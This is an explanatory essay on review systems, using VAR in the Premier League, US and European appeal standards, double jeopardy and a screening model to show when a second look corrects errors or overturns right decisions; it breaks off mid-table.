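# Review systems: catching errors without overturning correct decisions

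## The four things a review can do to a decision

In a review system, somebody takes a second look at a decision and has some power to change it. Appeal courts review verdicts, senior auditors check junior auditors' files, and factories re-inspect parts that have already passed inspection. Software developers now also have one language model (a program that writes text in answer to a request) check the output of another. People usually add a review because first decisions contain errors and a second look will catch some of them. But a reviewer can also replace a good decision with a bad one. How much power a reviewer should have depends heavily on how often each of these happens.

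A well-documented example comes from English football's Premier League. On 30 August 2025, Josh King scored for Fulham at Chelsea, and the referee, Rob Jones, gave the goal. The league uses a video assistant referee (VAR), who watches replays and can advise the referee to look again. The VAR that day, Michael Salisbury, sent Jones to a pitchside monitor to look at a Fulham player treading on a defender's foot in the build-up, and Jones cancelled the goal. Fulham lost 2–0. A five-person panel grades the league's big refereeing decisions every week, and it unanimously backed the original call, according to the BBC's *Fulham and Wolves wronged by VAR*. Howard Webb, the head of refereeing, also criticised the review in The Independent's *Howard Webb says VAR made ‘misjudgement’ in disallowing Fulham’s goal at Chelsea*: "It wasn't controversial, it was wrong."

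### Right or wrong, before and after

Jones's original call is the first decision, meaning the verdict, inspection result or model output under review. Overturning it means replacing it with a different one. A review has four possible outcomes, because the first decision can be right or wrong, and so can the decision that stands afterward.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
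| First decision right | Right decision kept | Wrongful reversal |
| First decision wrong | Recovery | Error left in place, or swapped for another error |

The decision on King's goal was wrongly reversed. The same round of matches also had an error that was left in place. Three of the five panel members thought Wolves should have had a penalty against Everton and that the VAR should have stepped in. The panel looked at 35 incidents from that round and judged the final outcome correct in the other 33. The total doesn't show how many of those 33 were correct from the start and how many, if any, were correct only after the VAR intervened.

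Comparing overall accuracy before and after review gives only the difference between recoveries (wrong decisions corrected) and wrongful reversals (right decisions overturned). A gain of ten correct decisions in a hundred could come from ten recoveries and no wrongful reversals, or from 25 recoveries and 15 wrongful reversals. Distinguishing these cases requires a paired record, in which the same decisions are scored before and after review by the same rule.

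### Recovery rate, harm rate and the break-even ratio

Three proportions are enough to work out what a review does to accuracy:

- Base accuracy, *a*, is the share of first decisions that are right before any review.
- The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of wrong first decisions that the review turns into right ones.
- The harm rate, *h*, is the share of right first decisions that the review turns into wrong ones.

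The recovery rate *r* is a share of the first decisions that were wrong, while the harm rate *h* is a share of those that were right. A 5% recovery rate and a 5% harm rate therefore represent the same number of decisions only if half of the first decisions were right.

Now take *N* decisions. Before the review, *aN* of them are right and (1 − *a*)*N* are wrong. The review repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones, which adds *r*(1 − *a*)*N* right decisions, and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, which takes away *haN*. Subtract and divide by *N*:

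change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any batch of decisions scored twice. The same identity appears under different names in several recent papers on language models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) refers to helpful and harmful flips, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the two terms in its title.

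Review raises accuracy when (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *ah*. Rearranged, that condition is

*r*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Review leaves accuracy unchanged when the recovery rate divided by the harm rate equals this ratio. The ratio depends only on the accuracy of the first decisions, and it rises steeply as that accuracy improves. Since the recovery rate can't exceed 100%, there is also a limit to the harm rate a reviewer can offset, even by repairing every error.

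| Base accuracy | Break-even ratio | Highest harm rate that perfect recovery could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

In the top row, the first decision-maker is tossing a coin, so to improve accuracy a reviewer only has to be more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one. Further down the table, that isn't nearly enough. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) notes that on yes/no questions with 90% base accuracy, a reviser who is twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one still lowers accuracy.

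Suppose a reviewer repairs 60% of the errors it sees and spoils 5% of the right decisions. If it reviews 1,000 decisions with a base accuracy of 90%, it repairs 60 of the 100 errors and spoils 45 of the 900 right decisions, so accuracy rises to 91.5%. If the base accuracy is 95%, it repairs 30 of the 50 errors and spoils about 48 of the 950 right decisions, so accuracy falls to about 93.2%.

The reviewer is the same in both cases. Its recovery rate is twelve times its harm rate, which is high enough for review to help when there are nine correct first decisions for every wrong one, but not when there are nineteen. This reviewer does more harm than good once base accuracy exceeds *r*/(*r* + *h*), or about 92.3%. An organisation can therefore make a useful review harmful by improving the accuracy of its first decisions while leaving the review step unchanged.

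The example assumes that *r* and *h* stay constant when base accuracy changes, but they may not. The errors left by a better first decision-maker are probably harder to spot, which would lower *r*. The rates also depend on how the review is set up. Tang and Lin found that the model GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 16.9% when the prompt described that assistant as a specialist. A harm rate measured for one reviewer, task and kind of case therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

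With that warning, the formula can be applied to real figures. The Premier League's *Other leagues in the world look up to our referees* (2025) gives the panel's findings for the first part of the 2024–25 season. On-field officials got 86% of key decisions right and 99 wrong, which implies roughly 700 decisions. The VAR intervened 70 times, correctly in 66 cases and wrongly in four. The recovery rate was therefore about two thirds, and the harm rate was about 0.7%, or four of some 600 correct decisions. The ratio of recovery to harm was about 100, far above the break-even ratio of just over six at 86% accuracy. These are estimates. The counts imply an accuracy of about 95% after review, while the league reports 96%. On this evidence, video review was well worth having for accuracy, even with wrongful reversals like King's.

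That sum treats one recovery as worth one wrongful reversal, which a criminal court would not accept. It also assumes that the panel was right, though the panel is itself a reviewer and its members disagree. Court decisions are even harder to assess, because the truth about a case may emerge years later or never. A Texas jury convicted Roy Criner of aggravated sexual assault in 1990. An appeals court voted two to one in September 1991 to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence. In December, the state's highest criminal court reinstated it, ruling that the lower court had misapplied the law. The Innocence Project's *Roy Criner* reports that DNA results in August 1997 indicated that the sperm from the crime was not his. The first appeal was therefore a recovery, and the second undid it, if "right" means identifying the right man. But the DNA doesn't settle the matter if "right" means correctly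 applying the law as it stood in 1991. Anyone who quotes a harm rate has to choose between these meanings first.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

A recovery takes two steps. The reviewer has to notice that the first decision is wrong, and then somebody has to come up with the right one.

The noticing step works like a medical test in which the "disease" is a wrong decision. Swets (2000) sets out the four outcomes of such a test using a radiologist looking for cancer, who can correctly report cancer (a true positive), correctly report none (a true negative), report cancer that is absent (a false positive), or miss cancer that is present (a false negative). A reviewer who flags a right decision as wrong produces a false positive. These outcomes compare the reviewer's opinion with the facts, whereas the four outcomes of a review compare the decision before the review with the decision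 after it. Reitich therefore separates the two sets, which are easy to confuse: a model that only labels an answer "correct" or "incorrect" has a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate, but it has no recovery rate until something happens to the answer.

When only two answers are possible, overturning a wrong decision always corrects it. If "goal" is wrong, then "no goal" is right. The recovery rate is then the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and the harm rate is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns.

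When there are many possible answers, a reviewer can detect an error without knowing the right answer. A doctor giving a second opinion may be sure that a patient doesn't have pneumonia but have no idea what the patient does have. If the reviewer detects a share *d* of the errors and corrects a share *s* of those, the recovery rate is *r* = *d* × *s*. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and corrects half of those has a recovery rate of 45%.

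When a question has only one right answer, changing a right answer always introduces an error, but changing a wrong answer may not fix it. If a multiple-choice question has four options and a reviewer replaces a rejected answer with one of the other three at random, a wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of being corrected. Otherwise, the reviewer replaces one error with another, and accuracy stays the same.

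When a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct answer, solving the problem afresh may limit the harm, since the new attempt can arrive at the original answer. Even then, a reviewer may detect many more errors than it repairs. In an experiment on 100 problems, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) had a model review its own answers and revise the ones it rejected. The model rejected 41 of its 48 wrong answers and 18 of its 52 right ones. Final accuracy rose by only six percentage points, too little to rule out chance in a sample of that size. The model corrected at most 24 of the 41 errors it detected, and it reached 24 only if all 18 of the right answers it rejected became wrong.

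### What a reviewer may do about an error

Reviewers also differ in what they may do when they disagree with a decision. Some may only comment, pointing out faults but leaving the decision with whoever made it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes an AI critic of this kind, which must list any demonstrable error and must not write a new answer. Other reviewers may send the decision back, requiring the first decision-maker to decide again without dictating the result. Others may replace the decision with their own. Escalation passes a disputed case to another reviewer, as when two examiners disagree about an essay and a third marks it.

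A single case can involve several of these powers. Michael Newberry has been under a life sentence for murder in Texas since 1997. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a visiting judge recommended a new trial, but this was only advice. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, which had the final say in the state, rejected the recommendation based on its own "independent review of the entire record". The US Supreme Court then ordered that court to reconsider, after the current district attorney said he couldn't support the verdict.

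A reviewer's power determines whose skill affects the result. When a reviewer can replace a decision, its mistakes go straight into the result. When it can only comment or send the decision back, the rates *r* and *h* describe the reviewer and the recipient together. A sensible recipient can ignore a false alarm, but may not do so in practice. A VAR formally only advises, and Jones was free to stick with his call, but referees follow the advice so reliably that it is close to a power to replace. Over the 2025–26 season, according to a BBC Sport tally that Adomonline republished, VAR reviews led to 105 overturned decisions and referees rejected the advice four times. The panel thought two of those four rejections were mistakes.

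Besides the reviewer's power, a review system has a standard of review, which sets what the reviewer must be sure of, and how sure, before overturning a decision. Premier League VARs are supposed to intervene only for "clear and obvious" errors, and Sky Sports reported that the King incident did not meet that bar.

People who design review systems disagree about how high that bar should be. Under fresh review, which lawyers call de novo review, the reviewer decides the matter again and gives the first decision no weight. Under deferential review, the reviewer lets the first decision stand unless it is clearly wrong, even if they would have decided otherwise. This leaves some known errors uncorrected. In 2025–26, the football panel counted 29 on-field mistakes that it considered too marginal for the VAR to correct. One-way review permits changes in one direction only, so a court might overturn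 convictions but never acquittals. Others would set the bar according to the harm each kind of error does, with reviewers overturning more readily where a surviving error does more damage than a wrongful reversal. And some defend review chiefly for its effect on later decisions, because decision-makers can learn from a published ruling or an inspector's report even when the original decision stands.

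## Fresh review and deferential review in the courts

Courts have long argued over how difficult it should be to overturn a decision, and they rarely settle on a single standard. A US federal appeals court may decide one question in a case afresh but leave the trial judge's answer to another in place even though it disagrees. Appeals courts usually review questions of law (what a rule means) afresh and defer to the trial judge on questions of fact (what happened). The Supreme Court explained the reasons for fresh review of law in a nursing student's lawsuit, and the reasons for deferential review of fact in a schoolteacher's lawsuit.

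### The case for deciding again

Sharon Russell was studying nursing at Salve Regina College in Rhode Island when she signed an agreement to lose an average of two pounds a week. She didn't keep to it, the college asked her to withdraw, and she sued for breach of contract. Her claim depended on a doctrine called substantial performance, under which someone who has kept most of a bargain in good faith can still enforce it. Rhode Island's top court had applied the doctrine only to construction contracts. The federal trial judge predicted that the court would extend it to students, partly because he had spent 18½ years as a state trial judge and had "a feel" for what the court would do. A jury awarded Russell $30,513.40. The federal appeals court let the award stand, citing its custom of deferring to trial judges on the law of their own states.

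In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the appeals court should have decided the legal question for itself, partly because trial and appeal judges work under different conditions. A trial judge sits alone in a fast-moving trial and spends much of the time on witnesses and evidence, while the lawyers have little chance to research fine points of law. Appeal judges start from a settled record, get fuller briefs on the legal questions, and sit in panels where they can test their reasoning on each other.

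The justices also wanted the law to be uniform. If appeals courts deferred, two federal judges in the same state could read the same state rule in opposite ways, and both readings would stand. A litigant's rights would then depend on which judge heard the case. A factual mistake, such as one about who said what at a meeting, mostly harms the people in that lawsuit, but a mistake about what the law means can affect everyone the law covers.

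The majority conceded that the choice of standard seldom changes the result. The two courts will often agree, and if the trial judge is clearly wrong, the appeals court will reverse under either standard. The choice matters only when the appeal judges would have answered an unsettled question differently but can't call the trial judge's answer clearly wrong. The justices cited *In re McLinn*, in which a panel indicated that it would uphold the decision under deferential review and reverse it under fresh review. Under deferential review, somebody in that position loses because of a reading of the law that the panel rejects. The moral argument for fresh review is that judges who see an error and can correct it have trouble justifying it to the person it hurts.

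Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority had undervalued experience. Russell's question had no settled answer, so the judges had to predict what another court would do. He found it sensible to give extra weight to the view of a judge who had watched that state's courts for 18 years. The majority replied that a trial judge who knows something useful can write it down for the appeals court to consider. It said appeal judges shouldn't rely on a colleague's "inarticulable intuitions", and that fresh review encourages trial judges to explain their reasoning. This is a good answer for knowledge that people can put into words, but a weaker one for a skill such as prediction, which people can have without being able to say how they do it. Neither side offered any evidence on whether local judges predict better.

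An appeals court that reviews a legal question afresh still works from the written record. Some systems instead repeat the whole trial, which lawyers call a trial de novo. In England and Wales, a defendant convicted in a magistrates' court can appeal to the Crown Court, which hears the witnesses again; the prosecution has no matching right. Virginia treats an appeal from its lowest trial courts as cancelling the first judgment. New Jersey takes a middle course in minor criminal and traffic cases, where a higher court makes its own findings but bases them on the record of the first hearing.

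In civil-law countries, which rely on comprehensive legal codes, an appeal has traditionally meant a second look at the facts as well as the law. A French appeals court can judge a whole dispute again. Since 2001, defendants convicted in a French assize court, where jurors and judges decide together, have been able to get a retrial before a second, larger assize court. Germany offers a full rehearing for less serious crimes, but the most serious cases start in a higher court and can be appealed only on the law. A reform that took effect in 2002 moved German civil appeals toward deference by requiring appeals courts to accept the first court's findings unless they have concrete reasons to doubt them.

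A rehearing deals with the complaint that reviewers never saw the witnesses, but it doesn't make the second decision better than the first. By then the witnesses have had months to forget what they saw or rehearse their testimony, and the second judge may be no more able than the first.

### The case for leaving the decision alone

Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, applied in 1975 to run the recreation programme of Bessemer City, North Carolina. She was the only woman among eight applicants. The four men on the selection committee voted for a 24-year-old who had just graduated in physical education, and the one woman, Auddie Boone, voted for Anderson. After a two-day trial, a federal judge found that the committee had turned Anderson down because of her sex and awarded her $30,397 in back pay. An appeals court read the same record, rejected three of the judge's main findings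 and reversed the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985).

One disputed finding was that Anderson was better qualified. The trial judge thought the job called for a broad range of activities, while the appeals court thought it was mainly about athletics. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the justices considered both readings plausible and would have let either stand had a trial judge adopted it. The appeals court erred by choosing between them, because under deferential review it could ask only whether the evidence could support the trial judge's reading.

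Another finding depended on a witness's tone of voice. Anderson testified that the committee had asked whether her husband approved of her applying. Boone said that nobody had asked the other candidates such questions, but then recalled making a "comment" to the successful applicant about his new wife. The trial judge took the comment as a sarcastic joke, and the appeals court took it as proof that the men had faced the same question. The trial judge had heard Boone testify, and the justices said that nobody could tell from a transcript which reading was right.

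Justice Byron White's opinion also gives reasons for deference that don't depend on seeing witnesses. Finding facts is a trial judge's main job, so trial judges get good at it. Repeating that work on appeal would probably add very little accuracy and take up a huge amount of judges' time. The parties have also already put their effort into persuading one judge, and White thought that making them persuade three more was too much.

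The standard that the appeals court had misapplied is called clear error. Its usual definition comes from *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that an appeals court may overturn a finding when all the evidence leaves it with a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. A year later, in another antitrust case, the Court added that a trial judge who chooses between two permissible views of the evidence has not clearly erred. One appeals court wrote that a clearly erroneous decision must seem "wrong with the force of a five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish", as quoted in Syfert's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, a digest of later citations.

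Clear error is hard to show, but reviewing courts do sometimes find it. In *Gypsum* itself, the government accused wallboard manufacturers of using patent licences to fix prices. The trial court found no common plan, and most of the industry's witnesses denied one. The justices overturned that finding and several others. Although the trial court was better placed to judge the witnesses, the justices gave the denials little weight because they conflicted with documents the companies had written at the time.

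That history suggests an objection to *Anderson*. If a finding rests entirely on documents, the appeal judges can read them as well as the trial judge can. White answered that the federal rule made no exception for such findings and that a trial judge's experience still counts. Blackmun agreed with the result but declined to join this part of the opinion, which he called a "broad dictum", and pointed to an earlier opinion he had joined that generally went the other way. Later in 1985 the rule-makers wrote White's position into the rule. Powell, also in *Anderson*, feared that overworked appeals courts would stop reading the record carefully and simply recite the standard. A reviewer who does that corrects nothing, and outsiders may find it hard to tell this from honest deference.

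Many questions mix law and fact. In *Buford v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court considered whether appeals courts should defer to trial judges on whether a defendant's earlier convictions belonged together for sentencing. Justice Breyer wrote for a unanimous Court that they should. According to the summary at Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, he reasoned that the question depended heavily on the facts of each case, that trial judges had more expertise in it, and that uniform precedents would be of limited value. Much the same considerations had led the Court to choose fresh review in *Salve Regina*.

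Appeal judges can sometimes review one part of a question afresh and defer to the trial judge on another. In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), the phrase "molecular weight" in a patent on a multiple sclerosis drug had three possible meanings. The trial judge relied partly on expert testimony to decide how a skilled chemist would understand it. The appeals court decided the matter afresh and struck the patent down. The Supreme Court held that appeal judges may interpret the patent for themselves but may reject the trial judge's findings on underlying facts only for clear error (quoted in *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin*, 2015). The appeals court reconsidered the case under this rule and struck the patent down again.

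### The ladder of standards

US federal courts sort these questions into a ladder, with the reviewer's freedom shrinking at each step down.

| Standard | Typical question | When the reviewer overturns |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review (de novo) | What a statute or rule means | The reviewer would have decided differently |
| Clear error | Facts that a trial judge found | The reviewer has a definite and firm conviction of a mistake |
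| Substantial evidence | Facts that a jury or a government agency found | No reasonable person could have reached the finding on this evidence |
| Abuse of discretion | How a judge ran the case, such as whether to extend a deadline | The choice falls outside the range of reasonable ones |

The lower steps are not strictly ranked, since judges apply them to different kinds of decision. When the decision is about a deadline, there may be no single right answer, so a reviewer who would have chosen differently hasn't necessarily found an error.

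An appeals court may find an error and still leave the judgment in place. Under the harmless-error rule, judges must disregard mistakes that didn't affect anyone's substantial rights, which usually means mistakes that made no difference to the result. For example, if a judge wrongly lets a jury hear a rumour about a defendant whom three cameras filmed committing the robbery, a guilty verdict is still almost certainly right. In a federal criminal case, the prosecution has to show that the error was harmless if the defence objected at the time. If the defence didn't object, the defence has to show that the error was plain and caused real harm.

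Without the harmless-error rule, appeals courts would undo many correct verdicts because of faulty procedure. But the rule requires appeal judges to estimate, from a transcript, what a jury would have done without the error. This is odd, because appeal judges defer on facts on the grounds that they can't judge witnesses from a transcript.

Courts can also change how much deference a whole class of questions receives. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges accepted a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although an agency's reasoning may still persuade them. They still review agencies' findings of fact deferentially.

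Litigants and judges fight over which level of deference applies because so much depends on it. In November 2025, a divided three-judge trial court blocked Texas's new congressional map after a nine-day hearing with 23 witnesses. Its 160-page opinion found that race had been the main factor in drawing the districts. The U.S. Supreme Court put that ruling on hold the following month in *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the trial court's finding had to stand because it was a plausible finding of fact. She accepted that the opposite finding might have deserved the same deference. She wrote that the Supreme Court was a higher court than the trial court but not "a better one" for deciding facts like these.

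Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, replied that clear-error review didn't apply because the trial court had misunderstood the law. He thought the challengers had to separate race from party politics and should have produced an alternative map that served the state's partisan aims equally well. Kagan answered that the lack of such a map didn't defeat their case when there was so much direct evidence. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the trial court's judgment in *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens*, with the same three justices, including Kagan, dissenting.

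Both sides accepted that appeal judges should defer on facts. They disagreed about whether the alleged mistake was one of fact or of law, which the reviewing court itself decides. Deferential review therefore restrains that court only to the extent that it, or a higher court, classifies mistakes honestly.

### When a good reviewer adds nothing

Kagan's distinction between a higher court and a better one rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a trial judge and a reviewer each get 90% of cases right. Under pure fresh review, the reviewer's answer always replaces the judge's, so the final accuracy is also 90%. The second hearing costs money without improving accuracy. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 90 of the judge's 100 errors and overturns 90 of the 900 correct decisions. The recovery rate (90%) is nine times the harm rate (10%), which is exactly the break-even ratio when the judge is 90%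 accurate.

Now suppose the reviewer can tell easy cases from hard ones. They feel sure in 60% of cases and are right in 98% of those. In the other 40% they feel unsure and are right 78% of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 90%. If they overturn only when sure, the reviewer's answer prevails in the sure cases and the first judge's answer stands in the rest:

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 90% = 94.8%

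| In 1,000 cases | Fresh review | Overturning only when sure |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries | 90 | about 59 |
| Wrongful reversals | 90 | about 11 |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 94.8% |

The deferential reviewer makes about 31 fewer recoveries but also about 79 fewer wrongful reversals. This is because an unsure reviewer who disagrees with the first judge is right only 28% of the time, since the first judge is usually right. Even a sure reviewer who disagrees is right about 84% of the time, well below 98%.

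This result assumes that each case has only two possible answers and that the reviewer is more accurate when sure. If the reviewer's confidence had nothing to do with their accuracy, overturning only when sure would leave the final accuracy at 90%. The result also assumes that the first judge and the reviewer make errors independently, which is probably the least realistic assumption. If the same cases are hard for both, so that the first judge is also right in 98% of the reviewer's sure cases and 78% of the unsure ones, the final accuracy is again 90% and the review adds nothing. Finally, the 90% must hold for the cases that reach the reviewer, and losing parties don't appeal at random. The economist Steven Shavell has modelled how they choose whether to appeal.

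Fresh review does better if the first judge is right only 70% of the time. With the same reviewer as before, it still gives the correct decision in 90% of cases, while overturning only when sure gives it in 86.8%. The better rule depends on whether the first judge or the reviewer is right more often in the cases where the reviewer is unsure. This roughly justifies reviewing questions of law afresh and deferring on questions of fact. A panel with good briefs may well decide a difficult legal question better than a hurried trial judge, even when the panel has doubts, but there is less reason to expect that when the question is whether a witness was joking.

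Using a panel can also improve accuracy. If three appeal judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. This is the best numerical argument for *Salve Regina*, although judges who read the same briefs and talk to each other won't be fully independent. But when the panel votes two to one to overturn an equally able trial judge, the four judges are evenly split, and letting the first decision stand in all those cases would also give 97.2% accuracy overall.

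Video review in football follows similar reasoning. The "clear and obvious error" test applies to matters of judgment, such as whether a tackle was a foul, and the referee's decision stands if it was reasonable. Video officials correct factual errors, such as whether a player was in an offside position, however small the margin, because they can measure it better than an official on the pitch can.

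### Why review has to stop somewhere

Reviewers can also be wrong, as Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about how far federal courts could re-examine convictions from state courts. He observed that a reversal by a higher court doesn't prove that justice has been done any better. He thought a super–Supreme Court, if there were one, would reverse a good share of the Supreme Court's own reversals. He described himself and his colleagues as "infallible only because we are final".

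The law professor Paul Bator argued in *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963) that the mere possibility of an error is never a sufficient reason to reopen a case. Any court may decide a case wrongly, including a court that reviews another's decision, so if possible error were enough, no case would ever close. Bator concluded that a later court should normally ask whether the earlier one gave the prisoner a full and fair hearing, not whether it decided the case correctly. He also thought that endless review used up time that courts needed for other cases and could weaken a trial judge's sense of responsibility, since someone else would always have the last word.

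The arithmetic partly supports him. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time, looks at the same evidence and always substitutes their own view adds nothing, and neither does the next one. But his argument holds only if later reviewers are in no better position than earlier ones, and wrongful convictions show that sometimes they are in a better one. A DNA test adds new evidence, which can settle a question that every earlier judge had to guess at.

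Roy Criner's case shows the harm that finality can do. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused him a new trial in 1998 despite the DNA result in his favour, and he remained in prison until the governor pardoned him in 2000. Neither of the defences Bator could offer, that the court had considered the new evidence and that some decision had to be final, explains why a decision should stand when the best available evidence contradicts it.

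Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge who shared many of Bator's worries, proposed an exception in *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970). He would have barred most late challenges to convictions but usually allowed them from prisoners with a credible claim that they hadn't committed the crime. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, applies a similar distinction. It began work in 1997 after several notorious wrongful convictions, and it can send a case back to an appeals court long after the ordinary appeals have ended. Except in unusual circumstances, it can do this only if there is evidence or an argument that the courts haven't already heard.

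## Review that can change decisions in one direction only

The commission that sends old convictions back to the English appeal courts cannot send back old acquittals. In many countries, convictions are also easier to appeal than acquittals. The argument for one-way review is that a wrongful conviction can put an innocent person in prison, which is much worse than letting a guilty one go, so reviewers should look only at decisions that might contain the worse error.

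### Blackstone's ratio

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) collects many other versions of this ratio. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale put the number of guilty people at five, Benjamin Franklin at a hundred, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides at a thousand where the penalty was death.

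According to *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, no one wants courts to acquit exactly ten guilty defendants for each innocent one they convict. The general preference matters more. *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* defines it as the view that courts should minimize false convictions, even if this produces more false acquittals and more errors overall.

Sceptics have attacked Blackstone's maxim for two centuries. Jeremy Bentham complained that writers kept raising the number of guilty people they would free to spare one innocent, and that someone who demanded absolute certainty would end up punishing nobody. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen compared the maxim to giving soldiers bad guns because it is better to miss ten enemies than to hit one friend. He thought the right trade-off depended on what the guilty men had been doing. Blackstone wrote when death was the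 only penalty for many crimes, and *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) finds that this history provides no compelling justification for his principle today.

Economists also object that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does, because both errors reduce how much offending raises the chance of punishment. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) explains that the standard theory therefore treats the two errors as equally bad for deterrence. Many people may agree, since *Aversion to Error*, in Criminal Legal News, reports research in which Americans rated the two errors as equally serious.

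There is still a good reason to count a false conviction as a worse error than a false acquittal. When someone else committed the crime, convicting the wrong person usually also leaves the guilty person free.

### Appeals against acquittals

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody may be "twice put in jeopardy of life or limb" for the same offence. In *Kepner v. United States* (1904), a case from the Philippines under a statute with the same wording, the Supreme Court held that this rules out government appeals against acquittals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that a defendant was in jeopardy only once in each case, from the start of the trial to the end of the last appeal.

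American courts apply the bar strictly. In *Fong Foo v. United States* (1962), a trial judge acquitted the defendants after hearing only the early prosecution witnesses, whom he didn't believe. Steinglass (1998) recounts in *The Justice System in Jeopardy* that the judge had grossly exceeded his authority, but the Supreme Court let the acquittals stand.

Prosecutors have some ways around the bar. *The Appeals Process*, by Rutz-Burri and McLean, notes that they may appeal against a ruling before the trial starts, for example if a judge excludes evidence that the police seized. They may also appeal if a judge acquits a defendant whom the jury has found guilty, because winning the appeal restores the jury's verdict without another trial. If a jury can't agree, prosecutors may try the defendant again. A different government may bring its own case. For example, after the police officers who beat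 Rodney King were acquitted in a California court, federal prosecutors tried them. *Comparative Double Jeopardy* (2026) argues that the many exceptions undercut the principle.

Justice Hugo Black gave the standard justification for the rule against double jeopardy in *Green v. United States* (1957). He wrote that the state, with all its resources, shouldn't be allowed to make repeated attempts to convict someone of the same offence, because each attempt brings embarrassment, expense and anxiety. Repeated trials also make it more likely that an innocent person will be convicted. If an innocent defendant has a 5% chance of conviction at each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of conviction over two trials is 9.75%. The real figure may be higher, since prosecutors can use the first trial to learn what the defence will say.

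Canada allows more review. Its prosecutors can appeal an acquittal, but only on a question of law. If a jury acquitted the defendant, the appeal court can order a new trial but can't convict. Parliament barred such convictions after Quebec's appeal court convicted Henry Morgentaler, a doctor whom a Montreal jury had acquitted of performing an illegal abortion.

A prosecution appeal in Canada led to the reversal of a correct acquittal. In 1986 a jury acquitted Guy Paul Morin of murdering Christine Jessop, his nine-year-old neighbor. The prosecution won a new trial on appeal, and a second jury convicted him in 1992. DNA evidence cleared him in 1995. Under the American rule, the acquittal would have ended the case.

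In England and Wales, prosecutors still can't appeal against a jury's acquittal, as Djukic notes in a comparison of appeal systems. But the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows a retrial after an acquittal for murder, rape and some other serious crimes. Prosecutors may apply once to the Court of Appeal to quash the acquittal, and only if they have new and compelling evidence and a retrial is in the interests of justice. This is an evidence gate, a rule that lets a reviewer overturn a decision only on evidence of a specified kind that others can check.

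Billy Dunlop was the first person convicted of murder through this route. Two juries had failed to agree on whether he killed Julie Hogg in 1989, and a court formally acquitted him in 1991. He later confessed, and he pleaded guilty in 2006. Under the American rule, the mistaken acquittal would have stood. *The Double Jeopardy Clause, Newly Discovered Evidence, and an Unofficial Exception* (DeBraccio, 2013) contrasts the UK, where Parliament could make the change by a simple majority vote, with the United States, which would need a constitutional amendment.

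### Two screeners in series or in parallel

Morin and Dunlop show that opening acquittals to review can produce either result. Which result is more common depends on how often the first and second decision-makers go wrong. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built a simple model of this while comparing centralised and decentralised economies.

In Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), two screeners judge investment projects. Each approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with the lower probability *p*₂. They tell each other only whether they approve, and their errors are independent.

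If a second screener reviews only the projects that the first approved, the system is a hierarchy. A project goes ahead only if both approve, so the reviewer can change a yes to a no but never the reverse. If the second screener reviews only the projects that the first refused, the system is a polyarchy. A project then goes ahead if either approves, so the reviewer can only change a no to a yes.

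Suppose each screener independently approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The hierarchy approves a project only if both screeners do, so it approves 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones. The polyarchy approves a project unless both screeners refuse it, so it approves 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of good projects and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of bad ones.

| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
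|---|---|---|
| One screener | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy (approvals reviewed) | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy (refusals reviewed) | 96% | 51% |

Each arrangement reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reviewing approvals stops most of the bad projects that the first screener let through, but also loses a fifth of the good ones. Reviewing refusals recovers most of the good projects that the first screener turned down, but also lets in many more bad ones.

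Here are the results for 1,000 projects, half of them good:

| Decisions reviewed | Number of reviews | Recoveries | Wrongful reversals | Right decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
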